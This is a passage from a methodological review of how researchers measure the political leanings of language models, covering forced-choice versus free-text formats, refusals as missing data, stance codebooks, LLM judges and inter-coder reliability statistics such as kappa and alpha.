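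To compare multiple choice with free text, the team asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text that took a clear stance on each statement. They worded each request in ten different ways. GPT-4 coded each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human coders on at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23.

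Rewording alone also changed many answers. In multiple choice, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers flipped in this way on 23 statements, and Mistral's on 14. But the 19 and 23 reversals between formats were counted from the majority answer across ten wordings, so a single odd phrasing cannot explain them.

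Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement. The reversals mostly moved both models' placements to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions, but this need not reflect a difference in politics. The published percentages correspond to moves to the right in 4 of 6 economic reversals for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral, which are too few to establish a shift. Of the 26 social reversals, 20 went in the libertarian direction, because disagreement was the libertarian answer to those statements. A model would produce the same pattern if it agreed too readily with statements on a list, or disagreed too readily when it had to write an opinion piece.

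The free-text condition was also less natural than it sounds, since models still had to take a clear stance. The test covered only two models from 2023, which cannot represent all later ones. *MillStone* (2025) cites more favourable research from 2024, which found that models, especially those with at least 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), made consistent value judgments across question types, paraphrases and languages.

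### Newer comparisons

Debevc and colleagues tested, in English only, whether a model's placement changes when it writes prose first. They compared their two-step procedure, in which the model writes prose and then matches it to an option, with reading the option probabilities straight after the question.

On the PCT's scale from −10 to +10, writing first moved the average placement by −0.65 on the economic axis and −0.72 on the social axis, slightly further towards the left and libertarian ends. Both uncertainty intervals included zero. When the Qwen models used their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, the differences from the direct method grew to −1.91 and −1.54. These estimates are fragile because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the two experiments.

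A much larger set of matched runs compared Qwen's thinking and non-thinking chat modes. In thinking mode, the economic placement was only 0.33 points further left, with no clear shift on the social axis. Placements were also less sensitive to the prompt, with the typical spread on the social axis roughly halved. But in some runs the model played a political persona, and the two modes used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

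Where both the model's text and the final classification gave an unambiguous answer, they agreed in 95.0% of cases, though in only 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model. Misread answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift in the larger models. Classification still loses a good deal of detail, because 28.6% of the explanations contained qualifying phrases and the four PCT options cannot record conditions or exceptions.

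Röttger and colleagues found that free text moved economic answers to the right, while Debevc and colleagues found a shift to the left. Both results are uncertain, and the studies used different models and writing tasks. There is no standard correction for converting a forced-choice placement into a free-text one.

POLI-SHIFT, the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues on politically loaded prompts, covers more developers and topics. The models rated statements on a five-point scale and, separately, wrote answers of up to 50 words. Three of the ten models tested then scored all the written answers, including their own, on the same scale. Across the seven models with downloadable weights, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.58, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The two scores fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases.

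In part of the experiment, however, the two formats also asked different questions. The multiple-choice version asked models to rate a claim, such as that immigration depresses wages, while the free-text version asked *how* immigration depresses wages. A model can reject the claim and still describe ways it might come true. Scoring errors in the free-text answers would also lower the correlation. The two formats might agree more closely on identical questions, but these results don't justify treating them as interchangeable.

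Some researchers now require agreement between formats before they record a stance. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions, wrote a reply to the politician and wrote a comment for sharing the post. A separate model coded the stance of the two texts. The researchers excluded a case if the three methods produced both support and opposition, or if no two methods gave the same stance.

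The filter is a sensible safeguard against answers that depend on the format, but it makes a model's answers look more stable than they are unless the reader knows how many cases it removed.

### The case for forced choice

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, defend the fixed format as a consistent and practical basis for comparison. They gave the PCT to seven models under 200,000 invented personas and collected more than 260 million responses. Free-text answers of 50 words each would have come to 13 billion words, which someone would have had to code. They accept that their format misses the richness of open-ended reasoning, but it gives every model and persona the same options, and the scores don't depend on a coder's judgment.

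Forced choice also tends to vary less from run to run than free text. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated each loaded prompt five times and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the five-point scale. In the tests of loaded terms, the average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 0.12 points in multiple choice and 0.51 in free text. For Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, it was almost zero in multiple choice and 0.36 in free text. Part of the free-text variation may come from the scoring.

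Only seven of the ten models were clearly steadier in multiple choice. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash varied about equally in both formats, and Qwen 3.6 27B was less steady in multiple choice, with an average gap of 1.71 points compared with 1.02 in free text. Researchers who choose multiple choice for its stability should therefore check that it is stable for the model they are testing.

How much these advantages matter depends on the test's purpose. A fixed format is reasonable for comparing thousands of personas, as long as it distorts each one's answers to a similar extent. It is less informative about ordinary conversations, where users rarely ask for an option letter. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble the intended use, checking results with many variations of the prompt, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

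### Refusals as missing data

Models answer some political questions and decline others. If the unanswered questions were a random sample, the remaining answers would still give a fair average. The average can be skewed when the chance of a refusal is related to the answer the model would otherwise have given. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", a term from Donald Rubin's 1976 work. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) applies the term to Americans who chose "neither agree nor disagree" on questions about race, because their party, education and other recorded traits could not account for that choice.

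Suppose a model averages −0.6 on six of ten items on the progressive–traditional axis and refuses the other four, which are about abortion. If it would have averaged +0.2 on those four, its average across all ten would be −0.28. The chart shows −0.6, more than twice as far towards the progressive pole. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score for abortion rights in POBs could be skewed in the same way, because it is based on 9% of the model's responses.

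Dropping the refused questions for every model makes the models comparable but changes what the questionnaire covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 value questions from the European Social Survey and excluded any that at least one model refused completely. The excluded questions included the two that people most often declined to answer, which asked where they placed themselves on the left–right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Such a rule is likely to leave the less sensitive questions.

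POLI-SHIFT shows how selective refusals can be. In one part of the experiment, each prompt began with a short biography of the user (for example, a man in his 40s who describes himself as conservative), followed by a multiple-choice survey question. The table gives the refusal rates on the first attempt for the four main models that refused more than 1% of these prompts.

| Model | All prompts | Abortion | Conservative user | Liberal user |
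|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 72% | 25.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 23% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | 30% | under 5 points' difference | under 5 points' difference |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | 17% | under 5 points' difference | under 5 points' difference |

Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the abortion prompts but only 4.5% of those on Gaza and 2.5% of those on Ukraine. An average of the answers it gave would therefore give little weight to abortion, an issue that usually counts heavily on the progressive–traditional axis. The model refused least often, 11.9% of the time, when the biography described the user as politically neutral.

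Gemini had a low refusal rate, but 41% of its biography prompts produced no usable rating, even after repeated attempts. Most of these responses gave an overview of the issue without choosing an option, and allowing longer answers did not help. The non-response rate was 47% for conservative users and 37% for liberal ones, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of this part of the analysis. The multiple-choice format was at least partly responsible, since Gemini responded to every free-text prompt in the other parts of the experiment. With free text, though, a coder would have to decide whether an overview is a balanced stance or no stance.

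Models also differ in which prompts they fail to answer. In one experiment in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no motivation, while Claude 3 Haiku did so only when the prompt encouraged it to reason towards one side. Two models with similar refusal rates may therefore have skipped different questions.

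Researchers often retry a prompt after a refusal. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues allowed up to six attempts per biography prompt. Retrying fills gaps, but the final data can then contain an ordinary-looking answer to a question the model usually refuses. If a model refuses a question 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 74% chance of answering at least once in six attempts. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) codes refusals separately, alongside its five-point scale, which at least keeps them visible.

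Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested how much the remaining missing answers could affect a result. Models tended to move towards the user's stated ideology, and Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.615 points on the five-point scale. The difference was 0.579 when the researchers used only the questions and profiles for which the model answered both kinds of user, and 0.551 when they counted the missing answers as neutral.

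They then filled in the missing answers with whatever values would make the difference as small or as large as possible. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference could lie anywhere from −0.045 to 1.146. That range includes zero, so the available answers alone cannot prove that the effect exists. The difference would reach the lower limit only if the missing answers were extreme and consistently pointed against the effect, which seems unlikely. For GPT-6 Luna, which eventually answered almost everything, the range was only 0.676 to 0.682. Researchers could report the same kind of range for a model's position on a political map, and it would be widest for the models that skip the most questions.

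## Coding a free-text answer as a stance

When asked whether the minimum wage should rise, a chatbot may write five sentences without answering yes or no. To turn such answers into stances, researchers write a codebook, a set of rules for assigning a code to each kind of answer. When a language model does the coding, researchers call it an LLM judge.

Political scientists have coded party programmes this way for decades. The Manifesto Project alone covers more than three million sentences from 5,000 manifestos, according to *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot answers often avoid taking a position, so the codebook needs rules for many borderline cases.

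### What the codebook has to settle

A coder can assign one code to the whole answer, to each sentence, or to each argument, though coding arguments yields a list of reasons more than a stance. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, found that models placed party manifestos more accurately when they scored each sentence and averaged the scores than when they scored the whole document. The choice of method made little difference for senators' tweets. For chatbot answers, though, coding the whole answer is usually safer, because a sentence such as "Opponents argue that it costs jobs" reports someone else's view, and a coder who sees it alone may take it for the model's own.

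Even a complete answer can be scored wrongly if the judge doesn't see the question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, questioned six chatbots on topics from abortion to Nazism and had two LLM judges score the answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the questions. When a user demanded a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, several chatbots wrote only "Yes". In many cases one judge scored this 5 and the other 0, although in context it was the strongest possible condemnation and deserved a 10. Timoneda added a rule to correct these scores.

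The codebook also has to name the target, which is what the stance is for or against. If the target is a carbon tax, an answer about the dangers of global warming might never mention it. The coding prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) does not count a merely related topic as the target, and it separates "not discussed" from "neutral".

A harder choice is whether to code what an answer emphasizes or what it endorses. *IssueBench* (2025), a test of how models write about 212 political issues, codes emphasis. It has five stance categories, from "only pro" (the text mentions only good aspects of the issue) to "only con", and a sixth for refusals. Timoneda codes endorsement, so a judge must first decide whether the chatbot presents a view as its own.

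The two codebooks treat balanced answers differently. Suppose one chatbot writes that both sides have merit and that it wouldn't pick one, while another writes that it can't take sides and then lists the arguments. *IssueBench* would count both as neutral. Timoneda counts the first as a position, because the chatbot adopts the balanced view, and the second as a refusal, which gets no score. Under this rule, all 900 of the answers on abortion from Google's Gemma counted as refusals, including many that set out both sides at length.

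How a study treats refusals can change its results. In Timoneda's experiment, with refusals left out, DeepSeek's answers on abortion moved 1.53 points towards the user's side for each step on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. When Timoneda scored refusals as 5, the midpoint, the figure fell to 0.36. Leaving refusals out can also hide a slight lean. Timoneda had scored 700 answers from a pilot study by hand, and the judges' labels excluded 555 of them, mostly as refusals. Timoneda had placed 203 of those 555 one point to the permissive side of the midpoint.

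Conditional answers often have no category of their own. On Timoneda's abortion scale, "legal with meaningful limits" scores 5, so firm support for a time limit gets the same score as finding both sides equally convincing. Osman and colleagues have their judge label answers as support, oppose, neutral or "not sure". Balanced answers count as neutral and mixed ones as "not sure", but two careful coders could easily disagree about which is which.

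The strength of a stance can mean how one-sided the text is or how far the proposed policy goes. *Templated or fully synthetic?*, which adapts the *IssueBench* categories, reserves the "mostly" codes for answers that devote about 75% of their content to one side. Timoneda's scale measures how far the policy goes, and hedging moves the score towards the middle only if it materially weakens the commitment. A hesitant call for a total ban on abortion is therefore mild when coded for one-sidedness but extreme on Timoneda's scale.

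Tie-break rules cover the cases that the rest of the codebook doesn't settle, and a badly worded one can make the scores unreliable. In a small pilot, Timoneda told the judges to count pushback against a user as a lean away from the user's side. When one user wanted an abortion ban with no exceptions, a chatbot replied that there should be some. One judge scored the reply 6 because it opposed the user, and the other scored it 3 because a ban with exceptions is still restrictive. The judges' scores in the pilot were slightly negatively correlated (−0.17). After Timoneda told them to score the position itself, regardless of the user's view, the correlation on a new set of 30 replies was 0.73.

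### Two routes to the axis

One way to place an answer about a carbon tax on an axis is to have a coder record whether it supports or opposes the tax, then take the sign from a fixed key that lists the polarity of every policy. The coder doesn't have to judge whether carbon taxes are progressive.

The key can come from the researchers or from outside data. *IssueBench* matched 20 of its 212 issues to a website where Americans vote on political questions, and compared the models' texts with the votes of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) uses the same six categories and compares the results with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. A key from outside data shows which parties or voters a model resembles, which is a narrower claim than calling the model progressive.

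The wrong sign on one policy in the key moves every model's score in the wrong direction. The PCT does not publish its key, so *The Hidden Bias* (2025) had people and three language models work out which axis and pole each statement belonged to. The people and the models agreed on most statements. Scoring with a fixed key also leaves out the reasons in an answer, even when they support the other pole.

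The other way is to have the coder rate the text directly on the axis. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had three LLM judges rate each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). A direct rating can reflect reasons, tone and omissions, and it works for answers that don't concern a specific policy.

The main danger of direct rating is that the result depends on the coder's own idea of what counts as progressive. A coder who regards gender-neutral language as ordinary good manners may rate an answer that recommends it as neutral, while another rates it as clearly progressive. If most answers contain something similar, the first coder will place the model nearer the centre than the second will. Fu and colleagues assume that this bias stays about the same across their experimental conditions and so cancels out when they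 measure how far a model shifts. That is reasonable for a shift, but a placement is a single position, so the bias remains in it.

Knowing which model wrote an answer can also influence the coder. To guard against this, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues hid the model's identity and the experimental condition from their three judges. They used the median of the judges' ratings.

A detailed codebook with a fixed key still involves political judgment, but readers can see it. On Catalan independence, Timoneda's rules code the answer "only within the constitutional framework" as leaning towards Spanish unity, because Timoneda treats an appeal to legality as a position. Some readers would call that answer neutral, and they can find the rule and rescore the answers. That is much harder when a judge has returned only a number on a left–right scale.

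### Four invented answers

The four answers below and the two codebooks are invented. Under the policy codebook, the coder scores the answer's final stance on the policy as 1 if it is clear and 0.5 if it is weak, and a key determines whether the score is positive or negative. Under the axis codebook, the coder weighs everything in the answer and rates it from −1 to +1. Negative scores stand for the collective or progressive pole.

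The first answer is about a carbon tax: "Yes, polluters should pay for the damage they cause. The government should return all the revenue to households in equal payments, so that people can decide for themselves how to spend it." Under the policy codebook, the answer scores −1 because it supports the tax and environmental rules are classed as collective in the key. Under the axis codebook, it might score 0 because the tax limits pollution for everyone's benefit but leaves the money and the decisions to individuals. Another coder could give −0.5 because equal payments favour poorer households. Because the answer says the government "should return" the revenue, the refund is a second proposal. Wording such as "provided that it returns" would make support for the tax conditional on the refund.

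The second is about schools: "Parents know their children better than officials do. They should be free to choose any school, including a religious one, and public funding should follow the child." The policy codebook gives +1 for parental choice. The axis codebook might give +0.5, since taxpayers still fund the schools. On the progressive–traditional axis, an American coder might rate the answer traditional because conservatives there often campaign for school choice, though someone else could see school choice as a way for poor children to leave bad schools. The text doesn't strongly support either reading.

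The third is about the minimum wage: "Supporters say a higher minimum wage reduces poverty and staff turnover. Opponents say it costs jobs and raises prices. Economists disagree about the size of these effects. On balance, a moderate increase seems reasonable." Under the policy codebook, this answer scores −0.5, for weak support. A coder who weighs the whole text would probably give it 0, because three of the four sentences are balanced. Without the last sentence, the answer would be coded as having no stance under the policy codebook, but its axis rating would stay the same.

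The fourth answer supports same-sex marriage: "Yes. Marriage is our oldest institution. It binds people to a home and to duties, and society is more stable when every couple is expected to marry." It scores −1 under the policy codebook, because the key codes support for same-sex marriage as progressive. It might score +0.5 under the axis codebook, because every reason in the answer appeals to custom and stability.

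| Invented answer | Axis | Policy codebook | Axis codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, revenue returned | Collective–individual | −1 | 0 |
| Parental choice of school | Collective–individual | +1 | +0.5 |
| Minimum wage, late lean | Collective–individual | −0.5 | 0 |
| Same-sex marriage for stability | Progressive–traditional | −1 | +0.5 |

The three answers on the collective–individual axis average −0.17 under the policy codebook and +0.17 under the axis codebook. The same model would therefore be slightly collective in one study and slightly individual in another, though neither coder made a mistake. The better codebook depends on what the placement is for. For the fourth answer, the policy code is more useful for predicting which laws the model will support, while the axis rating is more useful for predicting how it will argue about divorce.

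### Only "left" or "right"

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cruder scheme. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning, with no option for a balanced answer or a refusal. A left label counts as −1 and a right label as +1, and the model's score is the average.

Coding every answer as either left or right discards information about strength, so a faint lean in an answer about the minimum wage counts as much as a call to nationalize the banks. It also forces the judge to label balanced answers left or right. Suppose a model gives 25 left-leaning answers, 15 right-leaning ones and 60 balanced ones, and its score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. With a neutral category, the score would be −0.10. If the judge has to choose,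 and labels 40 of the balanced answers left and 20 right, the score becomes −0.30. Two-thirds of that score comes from how the judge labeled the balanced answers.

The prompt adds to the problem. In their published template, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to write from "a leaning perspective" and to make sure the evaluator can infer the leaning. Their finding that most of the models lean left by default therefore describes what the models write when told to lean, which may differ from what they write when only asked a question.

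The scheme suits the study's main purpose better. Zhang and colleagues trained models on left- or right-leaning texts about one topic and measured whether their answers on other topics moved in the same direction. A binary label can detect a large shift even if the starting point is unreliable.

### Language models as coders

Most of these studies rely on LLM judges, partly because they are cheap. Much of the early evidence that models can code political text came from Le Mens and Gallego. They asked models to place a text between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right), or to return "NA" if it had no political content. They tested this on 900 tweets by members of the US Congress, as well as on senators, British party manifestos, and European Parliament speeches in ten languages.

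The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks based on human coding or on senators' votes. On single tweets, these models were about as accurate as the average of four human coders. Coding the 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human coders.

For the tweets, neither the models nor the human coders received a definition of "left" or "right". The high correlation therefore shows that the models apply these words in their ordinary sense, but they might still not follow a codebook that defines an axis differently, for example by separating state provision from group loyalty.

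*Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may ignore a codebook's written definitions and fall back on the idea of a concept it acquired in training. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested four models on a related task, coding what one political actor does to another. Clearer definitions, examples and rules raised the average accuracy score from 0.457 to 0.633 out of 1. But listing the same codebook entries in reverse order changed 21.2% of the codes in a subset of 312 examples. Accurate codes therefore don't prove that a model is following the codebook.

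Benoit and colleagues, in an article for the *American Journal of Political Science*, used a more careful procedure on 235 manifestos in 21 languages. They had three models each summarize in English what a manifesto proposed on each of six issues. The same three models then scored every summary from 1 to 7, once with worked examples and once without. The researchers averaged these scores, up to 18 for each manifesto and issue. The codebook described all seven points in words, with 4 as a "balanced approach", and included an instruction to return "NA" if there was no clear position. An 11-point scale with only its two ends described had given worse results in an earlier trial.

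The averages correlated with expert surveys at 0.82 to 0.92 on the economy, social policy, immigration, the European Union and the environment. That is close to the best result possible, because two halves of the same expert panel correlate at only 0.84 to 0.95 on these issues. Removing party names from the summaries hardly changed the scores, so the models were probably not just recalling each party's reputation.

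On the sixth issue, the decentralization of power, the correlation was only 0.49. Nearly every manifesto favoured decentralization, while the experts saw large differences between the parties. Benoit and colleagues attribute this mismatch to parties' reluctance to publish unpopular positions and don't consider it a flaw in the method. But the models also agreed less with one another on this issue, which suggests that small differences between similar texts are hard to code.

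### From manifestos to hedged answers

Chatbot answers resemble the manifestos on decentralization more than those on immigration. Many chatbots give similar, balanced answers, so a coder has to detect small differences. Parties write manifestos to tell voters where they stand, and their positions range from the far left to the far right. A coder can make many small errors and still put such parties in the right order, but the same errors could easily change the order of ten chatbots with similar positions.

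A judge's ratings can also correlate highly with the experts' and still be off by a constant amount. If a judge rated every text one point too far to the left, the correlation would stay the same, but the judge could place a neutral chatbot on the left side of the map.

Benoit and colleagues also found that when a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini were more likely to report that there was none. Scores were missing in 9% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the summaries, compared with 21% when Claude did. Such an inference may well be right for a party, but if an LLM judge did the same for a chatbot that had avoided the question, it would record a stance the chatbot hadn't expressed.

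Studies of other kinds of text point to further errors. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models agreed least with human coders on texts that the humans disagreed about, and humans are likely to disagree about hedged answers. In the stance task of *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all the tested models softened strong political judgments towards neutral, an error that would move firm answers towards the centre of a map. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that models without special training overstated the link between a news article's emotional tone and its ideology. A judge with this bias could misclassify an answer that describes a policy's victims with sympathy and then supports the policy.

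The most direct evidence on model-written text comes from *IssueBench*, and it is more encouraging, at least about direction. Two researchers coded 500 model responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. The best of 13 LLM judges scored 0.77 out of 1 against their codes, and 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same code. It almost never confused pro with con. But the responses were essays, stories and other texts written on request, and more than half took a clear side. The judge's scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would code a short answer that sets out both sides and leans in its last line.

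## Agreement between coders

Two researchers coded 500 *IssueBench* responses by hand and gave the same code to 97.2% of them. Inter-coder reliability is the extent to which coders working separately give the same codes to the same responses. When it is high, the codes depend little on who did the coding. But 97.2% is hard to interpret by itself, because coders also agree by chance, and more often when most of the responses are alike.

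### Three measures

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

percent agreement = answers to which both coders give the same code ÷ all answers

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers calculate chance agreement by multiplying the share of answers one coder put in each category by the share the other coder put there, then adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would have if each had assigned the same number of each code at random.

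Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it in this way:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected from the overall mix of codes)

Alpha also equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It pools the codes of all coders, so it works for three judges as well as two, and it can be calculated even when one of them skipped some answers. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepted values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions.

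Stance codes often have an order, for example from "strongly against" through "balanced" to "strongly for". Plain kappa ignores the order, so confusing "for" with "strongly for" counts as heavily as confusing it with "strongly against". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost. With quadratic weights, the most common choice, a gap of one step costs 1, two steps cost 4 and four steps cost 16:

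weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost ÷ average cost expected by chance)

Alpha has an ordinal version that also penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is usually the best choice for ordered stance codes because it can handle three or more coders and missing codes, which many studies have. "No stance" doesn't belong on the scale, though. Researchers can first use plain kappa or alpha to measure how well coders agree on whether an answer takes a stance, and then use ordinal alpha for the answers that take one.

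Exact agreement tends to be low on an ordered scale even when the coders' ratings are close. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with five-point ratings, three LLM judges gave identical scores only 59% of the time, but they were within one point of each other 92% of the time and their ordinal alpha was 0.82. Three human raters had an alpha of 0.69. The judges also scored 0.21 points lower than the humans on average. A constant gap like this would shift every model on a political map.

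### When nearly every answer falls on one side

Suppose two coders read 100 answers from one model and mark each as progressive or not.

| | Coder B: progressive | Coder B: not progressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: progressive | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Coder A: not progressive | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 3 answers, or 88%. But each coder calls 91% of the answers progressive, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement:

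chance agreement = 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.836

kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

Alpha is also about 0.27. If the model's answers had been evenly split, with 44 that both coders called progressive, 44 that neither called progressive and the same 12 disagreements, agreement would still be 88% but kappa would be 0.76.

The low kappa is a useful warning against relying on percent agreement. Someone who marked every answer "progressive" without reading it would agree with coder A 91% of the time, more often than coder B does, but would have a kappa of zero.

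Real coding tasks produce the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students code texts from 14 published political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the texts belonged to the category of interest. The students agreed on more than 85% of the texts in each of these four, yet alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts per study, changing one code could shift alpha considerably.

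This matters for political placements because most chat models lean the same way on most items. In the example, both coders would report that 91% of the model's answers are progressive, so the overall placement hardly depends on who did the coding. But they agreed on only three of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked as not progressive. A paper that used these codes to list the issues on which the model departs from its usual lean would have little evidence for its list.

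Kappa also tends to be lower for a model that leans heavily one way than for a model with mixed views, even when the same two coders work just as carefully. Comparing kappas across models is therefore risky, and so is treating a low one as proof of careless work. Researchers can publish the full table of codes. They can also test the coders on a sample with plenty of answers from both sides, which may require telling a model to argue for the traditional position.

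### How far POLI-SHIFT's judges agreed

POLI-SHIFT, the experiment on politically loaded prompts, records in unusual detail how LLM judges behave on political answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared three judges, Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout, in pairs on about 16,000 answers from the seven models with downloadable weights and 6,900 from the three closed commercial models. The table gives the range across the three pairs of judges.

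| Measure | Downloadable models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.70–0.79 | 0.44–0.62 |
| Same score on the five-point scale | 55–70% | 36–48% |
| Scores within one point | 85–90% | 70–79% |
| Same category (anti, neutral or pro) | 70–78% | 40–58% |

Agreement on the closed models' answers is poor. Gemma and Llama matched on 39.7% of them, while two judges choosing evenly and at random among three categories would match a third of the time. If one category was much more common than the others, chance agreement would have been higher. The paper reports no kappa or alpha, so it is uncertain how far the agreement exceeded chance. One likely reason for the gap is that closed models hedge more, which leaves the judges to decide whether a faint lean counts.

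Three members of the research team also rated 200 answers. The median of their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the median of the judges' scores. The two medians were within one point for 95% of the answers and fell in the same category for 80.5%. The average correlation between raters was 0.77 among the team members and 0.79 among the judges. One team member's ratings differed noticeably from the other two's, apparently because that person chose the neutral rating when an answer hedged.

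This is good evidence that the judges can follow a stance scale on ordinary answers. But all 200 answers came from the downloadable models, so the check does not cover the answers on which the judges agreed least. The annotators also belonged to the team that designed the study, and outsiders might have read the answers differently.

Fu and colleagues found weaker agreement in a harder test, which used 100 answers from the experimental condition in which their three judges agreed least. The judges' average correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.63, so each average accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. A check on the closed models' answers in POLI-SHIFT might well have given a figure closer to 0.63 than to 0.85.

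### What each level of agreement can support

The main finding of POLI-SHIFT is that models shift towards the side whose wording a prompt uses, and this finding does not depend on the choice of judge. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recalculated the effects of loaded terms and loaded premises for all ten models, using one judge at a time. All 60 effects were positive and statistically significant, and they differed from the three-judge result by 0.09 points on average.

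Averages like these can be reliable even when judges disagree considerably on single answers. If a judge's random error on one answer is typically 0.8 points and the errors are independent, the error in an average of 64 answers is about 0.1 points. A judge's constant lean to one side also mostly cancels out, because each effect is a difference between two scores.

Rankings of models are less reliable when agreement between coders is low. Among the downloadable models, loaded terms moved DeepSeek V4 Flash the most and Qwen 3.6 27B the least, whichever judge did the scoring. Among the closed models, the order depended on the judge. With Gemma as judge, the terms moved GPT-6 Luna by 0.53 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.13. With Command A as judge, they moved GPT-6 Luna by 0.26 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.33.

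Counts of answers that change sides depend even more on the choice of judge. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted a reversal when a change of terms moved an answer from one side of the neutral midpoint to the other. For free-text answers from the downloadable models, the reversal rate was 7.8% with Command A as the only judge, 8.4% with Gemma and 20.5% with Llama. Using the median of the three judges' scores gave 9.8%. Llama probably used the neutral score less often, which would put more faintly leaning answers on one side or the other.

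The choice of judge affects the study's main figure of 16.9%, which averages the reversal rates for multiple choice and free text. It would have been about 16% with Command A alone and 22% with Llama alone. Closed models reversed less often than downloadable ones under every judge, though.

Statements about a single answer need the highest agreement. If two judges put only 70% of answers in the same category, a researcher should read an answer before quoting it as an example of a model's bias. High agreement is not enough to show which side of the centre a model is on, because the judges may share a wrong idea of where the centre is.

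### Evidence from open survey answers

Studies of people's answers to open survey questions show where coders tend to disagree. These answers are fairly similar to chatbot answers, since both are short replies to a set question and many are conditional or evasive.

Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party. The two researchers agreed on a code for every answer, from a list of 15. Two student assistants and eight language models then coded the answers using the same instructions. The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' codes, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 0.72. The students' kappa with each other was 0.60. Some of the cheaper models did considerably worse than the students.

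Both students matched the researchers on 55.6% of the answers, and the models were highly accurate on those. They were much less accurate on the other 44.4%, where at least one student had chosen a different code. Giving the models 200 coded examples helped most with these ambiguous answers. Accuracy here means agreement with the two people who wrote the coding scheme, so a model may have been marked wrong on an ambiguous answer only because it read the answer differently.

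Hudde and Taflinger also checked whether the differences between coders affected a substantive result. People who had written that they were unwilling to date across party lines reacted more negatively to dating profiles from the other party, and the estimated size of this reaction was nearly the same whether researchers, students or models coded the answers. As in POLI-SHIFT, the average result was more stable than the codes for individual answers.

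Nakamura and colleagues measured the effect of ambiguity more directly, with 13 language models and the three doctoral students. They sorted the texts by whether two of the students agreed, then compared each model with the third. In the seven studies with higher human reliability, the models' average agreement with the third student was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they didn't. The models also disagreed with one another far more on texts the students disagreed on.

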